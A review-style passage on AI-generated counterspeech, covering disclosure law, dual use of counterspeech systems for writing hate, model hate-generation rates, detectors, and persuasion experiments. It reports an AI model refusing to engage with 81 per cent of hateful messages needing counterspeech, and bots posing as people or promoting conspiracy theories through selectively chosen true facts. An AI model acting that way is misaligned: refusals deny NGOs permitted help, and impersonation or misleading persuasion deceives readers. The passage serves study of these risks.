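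### Which rules apply to automated replies

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which Rauchfleisch and Jungherr note has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. It doesn't prescribe a particular label. Anyone who offers a counterspeech bot in the EU would find it hard to meet this duty if the bot had a human-sounding name and a feed of sunset photographs.

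The duty to disclose covers the use of AI but not its purpose. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that the law should cover purpose too, because that was the information that changed how people reacted. Their model is the EU's rules on political advertising, which require advertisers to name the sponsor but do not apply to chatbots. The AI Act also bans systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques to distort people's behaviour and impair their decisions. That ban is unlikely to cover an ordinary civil reply.

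A person who posts a reply with AI help is in a different position, because readers are dealing with that person. Article 50 has a separate rule for AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, with an exception when someone has reviewed the text and takes editorial responsibility for it. *Counterspeakers' Perspectives* makes a similar distinction. It recommends that any bot should clearly disclose that it isn't human, but finds it less clear how much people should disclose when they write a reply with AI.

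Platforms and AI companies add their own rules. Reddit forbids users to impersonate a person or organisation in a misleading way, and a moderator of r/ChangeMyView told Retraction Watch that the Zurich accounts had broken that rule. Individual forums can have stricter rules, as r/ChangeMyView did. The 2025 version of OpenAI's usage policies, which Jaidka and Ahmed cite, requires disclosure when people interact with an automated system. A labelled bot could therefore comply with European law and its model supplier's rules and still not be allowed to post in a particular forum.

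These rules are hard to enforce against an operator who ignores them. The Zurich accounts posted for about four months, and the moderators learned of them only because the researchers told them. Reddit has since improved its automated detection, according to Research Live, but the next operator may not plan to tell anyone.

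## Dual use: the same ability turned to writing hate

A language model that can answer a hateful comment can usually write one too. This is an example of dual use, where one ability can serve both protective and harmful purposes. Counterspeech research probably adds little to the supply of machine-written hate, because open models, which anyone can download and run, already produce it in large quantities. The more serious problem is that hate can do harm through volume alone, while counterspeech usually has to convince or deter somebody.

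### Running a counterspeech system in reverse

The more ambitious counterspeech systems profile the person who sent a hateful message, choose a strategy and write a reply to fit. The same steps would work just as well for someone who wanted to spread hate. They could search people's posting histories for those who worry about local taxes, then have the model write them messages blaming immigrants for those taxes.

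Kronfeld, Gogawale and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement*, built a system that would need very little change to write hate. It writes replies to pro-Russian claims about the war in Ukraine. Eighteen AI agents, each imitating a real pro-Russian user of X, score every draft for how persuasive, moving and shareable it is, and list its strengths and weaknesses. Another agent then rewrites the instructions used to write the draft, and the cycle repeats up to 25 times. None of these steps depends on which side the message takes, and Kronfeld and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use a similar process to improve harmful messages.

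The loop seems to improve the writing. Two human judges preferred the refined replies to unrefined ones in about 82 per cent of comparisons. But the test of whether the replies weaken pro-Russian claims used the imitation users again, so nobody knows whether these replies, or those from a reversed version of the loop, would change a real person's mind.

The team took the system's rhetorical techniques from earlier research, including work on propaganda. In a pilot study with five students, fear-mongering did best at stirring emotion, and "card stacking" (showing only the evidence for one's own side) did best at making people want to share a reply. Kronfeld and colleagues say that their framework excludes deceptive tactics, which is hard to reconcile with card stacking.

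The team published their code and starting prompts but withheld the refined prompts, the full list of techniques and all the material on the imitated users. Withholding the list probably achieves little, because the list draws on published work. The material on the users is more sensitive. The team had not contacted these people, and the material might help somebody impersonate them, since the imitations scored 86 per cent on a test of whether their style matched the right account.

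### Collections that include the hate

A model learns to write counterspeech from examples of hateful messages paired with replies. *CONAN* (2019), an early collection of such pairs, was designed so that both the messages and the replies could be distributed. Developers normally train a model to write the reply when given the hateful message, but they could use the same pairs to train it to write the hateful message.

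In some projects, a model wrote the hate as well as the counterspeech. Fanton, Bonaldi and colleagues (2021) used this method in *Human-in-the-Loop for Data Collection* to make MultiTarget-CONAN, the collection that Damo and colleagues later compared with newer models. Twenty experts from two NGOs supplied the first 880 pairs of hateful messages and replies. The team trained GPT-2 on these and had it write new pairs, with the hateful message first. Three trained reviewers discarded the bad pairs and corrected others, and the team added the results to the training data for the next round. Reviewers discarded 63 per cent of the pairs in the first round and 39 per cent in the fourth. The finished collection has about 5,000 pairs.

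The hateful halves of the pairs became much more repetitive than the replies, and by the fourth round more than half of the new pairs were about Muslims. A model trained on the pairs in reverse, to write hate, would therefore have learned a narrow set of stereotypes, but such narrow data is also poor material for training a model to reply. In later rounds, the team prompted GPT-2 with offensive statements from another research collection, among other changes, and the hate became more varied, which made the data more useful for both counterspeech and misuse.

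The precautions that Fanton and colleagues describe mostly protected the reviewers, who worked no more than two or three hours a day and met the researchers every week to discuss any distress. The team also argued that a model should only suggest replies, with a person at an NGO making the final decision. Neither precaution stops someone from downloading the collection to use its hateful half.

Later projects paid more attention to misuse. *Human-Machine Collaboration Approaches to Build a Dialogue Dataset for Hate Speech Countering* (2022) presents more than 3,000 fictional dialogues between a hateful poster and an NGO worker. The researchers generated some of them by having two models exchange messages, one trained to write only hate and the other only replies. To limit misuse, they kept the hate simple and stereotypical and always ended the dialogues with counterspeech. Keeping the hate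 simple limits what a model can learn from it, but ending with counterspeech offers no protection because anyone can delete the final reply.

*Using Pre-Trained Language Models for Producing Counter Narratives Against Hate Speech* (2022) also released its models only on request and for research. It withheld the type that writes by continuing a text, because such a model might go on to produce new hate. In *Thorny Roses* (2023), a survey of language researchers about dual use, some respondents reported measures such as limiting access to data and code, while others took none.

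### How readily models write hate

In *Decoding Hate*, Piot and Parapar (2025) gave seven models more than 26,000 hateful messages without any instructions. About 4,400 of the messages came from collections that pair hateful messages with counterspeech. According to a classifier, LLaMA 2 responded with more hate to 68 per cent of those 4,400 and Mistral to 59 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for GPT-4 and Gemini.

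When the researchers added an instruction to respond with counterspeech, the figures fell to 11 per cent for LLaMA 2 and 16 per cent for Mistral. These figures are probably still too high, because the classifier flagged more answers as hateful than human readers did. In a sample of 100 answers from each model, it flagged 10 from LLaMA 2 and 19 from Mistral, while the readers found none and four. Kronfeld and colleagues noticed a similar problem with software that rates offensiveness, which gave high scores even to replies written by experts. They suspect that the software reacts to the hateful claim that a reply has to repeat to reject it.

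These models are old, but the result shows that changing a model's instructions can be enough to switch it from writing mostly counterspeech to writing mostly hate. Whoever runs an open model controls its instructions.

More recently, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaHate*, sent the same 155,380 requests to each of eight models to collect machine-written hate for training detectors. The requests asked for favourable or hostile statements about 34 groups. The three commercial models answered between 12 and 71 per cent of the requests, and about 4 per cent of their answers were hateful. The five open models answered 67 to 99 per cent, and 15 to 19 per cent of their answers were hateful. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives between 0.5 and 2.5 hateful texts per 100 requests for the commercial models, and between 11 and 19 for the open ones.

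Half of the requests asked for something favourable, so these rates understate how often a model produces hate when someone wants it. Six automated judges decided which answers were hateful. Four of them were also among the models tested, but the judges' verdicts matched the majority view of human readers in 87 per cent of a sample. The paper is inconsistent about one commercial model, GPT-4o mini. Its main results give a hateful-answer rate of 3.6 per cent for the model, but another breakdown implies about 15 per cent, which would put it close to the open models.

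None of the eight models was among the strongest of late 2026, and the open ones were small enough to run on a single graphics processor. Together, the eight produced about 110,000 hateful texts for roughly $120 in fees and 40 hours of computing. Fanton and colleagues' reviewers had needed 18 weeks to assemble 5,000 pairs, though they spent most of that time checking and correcting them.

### Whether detectors catch it

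Platforms can remove machine-written hate if their software recognises it. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors on 7,838 texts that six language models had written and the researchers had labelled by hand. The best detector had an F1 score of 0.86 and Perspective API had 0.82, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed hate and false alarms.

Detectors scored much lower on GPT-4, the newest model in the test. Perspective API's score dropped from 0.88 on texts by GPT-3.5 to 0.62 on texts by GPT-4, and OpenAI's own moderation service scored only 0.66 on GPT-4. False alarms, rather than missed hate, seem to explain much of the drop. Swearing appeared in 53 per cent of harmless texts by GPT-4, compared with 17 per cent of those by GPT-3.5, and Perspective API correctly cleared only 46 per cent of GPT-4's harmless texts. A platform that relied on such a detector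 would delete many innocent comments, probably including some counterspeech.

Detectors also miss some hate. Zhang and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, on the same 7,838 texts, and it missed about one hateful text in five. Its F1 score was 0.93 for texts about Christians but 0.64 for texts about straight people. Its overall score was 0.85 on these texts but 0.56 on a collection of comments written by people, so machine-written hate is not necessarily harder to detect.

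How easily persuasion can be detected may depend more on its style than on whether a person or a model wrote it. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?*, Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026) found that overt persuasion written by a model can be easier to detect than human writing, while subtle persuasion written by a model is consistently harder. People don't reliably recognise machine-written text either. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, readers took 59 per cent of the machine-written samples for human work.

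Machine-written hate can also improve hate detectors. A small detector that Zhang and colleagues trained on their collection averaged 0.78 across four outside tests and beat OpenAI's moderation service on two of them. A ban on research that generates hate would therefore also deprive platforms of a source of better detectors.

### Persuading people of something false

Experiments have also tested whether machine-written text persuades people when the aim is harmful. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, took six articles from covert campaigns that investigators had traced to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write others making the same points. In December 2021, they showed articles to 8,221 Americans. Of people who had not read an article on a subject, 24.4 per cent agreed with the propaganda's main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those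 who had read the real propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who had read an article by GPT-3.

When a person discarded the two GPT-3 articles out of 18 that missed the point, agreement rose to 45.6 per cent, which was statistically indistinguishable from the figure for the original propaganda. With better prompts and the best of three articles on each topic, agreement was 52.7 per cent. But the researchers chose the best articles by how well they had persuaded participants, so some of the lead over the original propaganda is probably luck. GPT-3 is now old, and current models would probably not need this human help.

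Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested the same models arguing for and against conspiracy theories. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model. The researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against the theory. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

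| Model | When it argued for the theory | When it argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without an instruction to be accurate, these models were about as good at spreading a doubtful belief as at weakening it. Participants even rated the arguments for the theory as stronger and more informative than those against it. GPT-4o's normal safeguards made almost no difference. But GPT-5.2 argued for the theory in only about a fifth of the conversations where it had been told to, and usually argued against it instead, so belief fell by 14 points.

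Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote a theory by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk one largely intact. This is encouraging for counterspeech, which doesn't depend on false claims. But when told to be accurate, the model still raised belief in the theory a little, because a model can mislead people by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, which fact-checking each sentence would not catch.

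Two other results favour the truth. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the falsehoods lowered belief by 19 points, to slightly below where it had started. In the last experiment, participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Debunking reduced the share of people who would publicly support the theory by 24 percentage points. Promotion by Claude, Gemini or Grok raised it by only four to nine points, and none of the increases was statistically significant.

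Both results may understate the danger of AI-written hate. Participants received an immediate correction explicitly stating that the AI had misled them, which someone who has just talked to a propagandist's bot is unlikely to get. Participants may also have avoided sharing because they feared looking foolish, a fear that would be weaker on a forum where most people already agree.

The antisemitic theories that Rabb and colleagues studied are the clearest link between these experiments and hate speech. Conversations with a model weakened belief in those theories, and Costello and colleagues' results suggest that such conversations could also strengthen it in people who are undecided. Neither team tested this directly. It is less clear that a model could create contempt for a group when no factual claim is involved, because AI conversations about immigrants and transgender people did little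 to improve feelings toward them.

### What operators have done with it

Rogers notes that extremists already use language models to create and share content. The best-known example on an open forum is GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously racist section of 4chan. According to Shen and colleagues, bots running it posted 15,000 messages in a day, around a tenth of all posts on the site. They also found that users had designed custom versions of ChatGPT to write hateful posts, and that these were in OpenAI's public store.

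Most of the detailed cases concern political influence, not hate speech. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network, that sometimes used ChatGPT to write batches of short comments for X and Telegram. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented Americans and Chinese immigrants to voice support for an influencer who criticised the United States. The operators also asked for code to automate logins on several platforms.

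Fluent comments may still reach few readers. Another campaign, very likely run from Russia, posted comments written by ChatGPT on five platforms, and OpenAI judged that it had reached relatively small audiences. Operators typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026). Even when a model writes the comments, operators still need accounts that people read and platforms don't suspend.

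An operator who already has an outlet may gain more. *Generative propaganda* reports that DC Weekly, a state-backed propaganda site, published more articles on a wider range of subjects after it adopted AI tools.

This record is incomplete because OpenAI can report only on people it caught misusing its own models. It would not see anyone running an open model on their own computer, which Zhang and colleagues' results suggest is what someone who wanted to write hate would do.

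### What counterspeech research adds

The fair way to judge research is by its marginal risk, meaning the harm it makes possible beyond what people could do anyway. That risk looks very small for the paired collections, which contain a few thousand simplified hateful sentences, while forums contain millions of real ones. GPT-4chan was trained on forum posts and did not need a counterspeech collection. Open models can now write hate without extra training.

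The marginal risk of a system like Kronfeld and colleagues' is harder to dismiss. They argue that it lies "more in convenience than in new capability", because the system is a cheap substitute for testing messages on real people. That seems right, but convenience matters when the people who might misuse a tool are malicious but not very skilled. The strongest reassurance is that tailoring has not achieved much so far. It added less than half a point in the political experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, and in the field experiment by Bär and colleagues, AI replies written for each tweet did no better than prewritten ones. A propagandist who copied these systems would have little reason to expect better results.

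But hateful comments can do harm without persuading anyone. A member of the attacked group who opens a thread and finds forty hostile comments may leave, even if the comments are poorly written. Bystanders may conclude that most people on the page agree with them. Potential counterspeakers, who already worry about retaliation, have more reason to stay out of it. A model that can write mediocre comments in large numbers is therefore very useful to people who want to spread hate.

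Posting in volume helps counterspeakers less than it helps people spreading hate. Forty automated replies might make disapproval more visible, but a bot's disapproval may not count as a norm, and European law requires bots to make clear that they are AI. A hateful operator can ignore that law and let every account pass for a person. The target has no way of knowing that one person runs them all, and may be frightened.

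Safeguards in commercial models make it harder to generate hate with them, but hateful users can turn to open models instead. The safeguards can also block counterspeech. In a sample of messages from the counterspeech collections, Piot and Parapar found that Gemini declined to engage with 81 per cent and wrote counterspeech for only 10 per cent. They gave it no instructions, so a direct request for a reply might have worked better. Still, an NGO that relies on a commercial model could find that it refuses to respond to the comments that most need answering.

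A safeguard against false claims is better targeted than one that blocks a whole subject. The accuracy instruction in Costello and colleagues' experiment weakened one side and left the other almost unchanged. But it would not stop insults and threats, which contain no factual claims. It also works only as long as the person running the model chooses to keep it.

### Automated replies to dissent

Counterspeech systems can also cause harm when nobody uses them to write hate. Whoever decides which comments deserve a reply can aim the system at lawful opinions. *ParsCN* (2026), a collection of replies in Persian, warns that systems trained on such data must not suppress "legitimate, critical expression".

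Research already blurs the boundary. The system from Kronfeld and colleagues answers 20 narratives that they describe as hateful or misleading. Five concern Western aggression and NATO's broken promises, five concern Western manipulation and moral decay, and two concern economic warfare and war profits. Many people lawfully hold versions of these views, and some would hold them even if Russia had never promoted them. Answering such claims is a normal part of political argument, but calling the answers counterspeech makes a political position sound like a safety measure.

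Governments have an interest in tools of this kind. In February 2026, OpenAI reported signs that Chinese law enforcement was putting heavy, long-term resources into silencing critics, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). When one person associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, it refused. But a commercial model could easily produce polite replies to "hateful" critics of the government, because that request might look much more innocent.

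Defenders of counterspeech answer that it removes nothing. *Towards Knowledge-Grounded Counter Narrative Generation for Hate Speech* (2021) presents it as preferable to content moderation, partly because it does not hinder freedom of expression. This is a real advantage, because a critic's post stays up alongside the automated rebuttal and readers can judge both. If the system has answered the wrong person, that person can say so, which is harder after a deletion.

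A reply can discourage someone from writing more. In the experiment by Hangartner and colleagues, people who received one empathetic reply tweeted less overall as well as less hatefully. If a single gentle message can have that effect, hundreds of hostile ones could well silence a dissident without anyone deleting the dissident's posts. A warning that an employer might read a post is also much more sinister when a government sends it to a critic.

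The defence is therefore strongest for a single civil reply from an account whose operator is disclosed. Human review adds some protection if the reviewers are free to decide that a post needs no answer. Reviewers in the Polish trial by Podolak and colleagues often made that decision, but a government that wanted to wear down its critics would have no reason to hire such reviewers.
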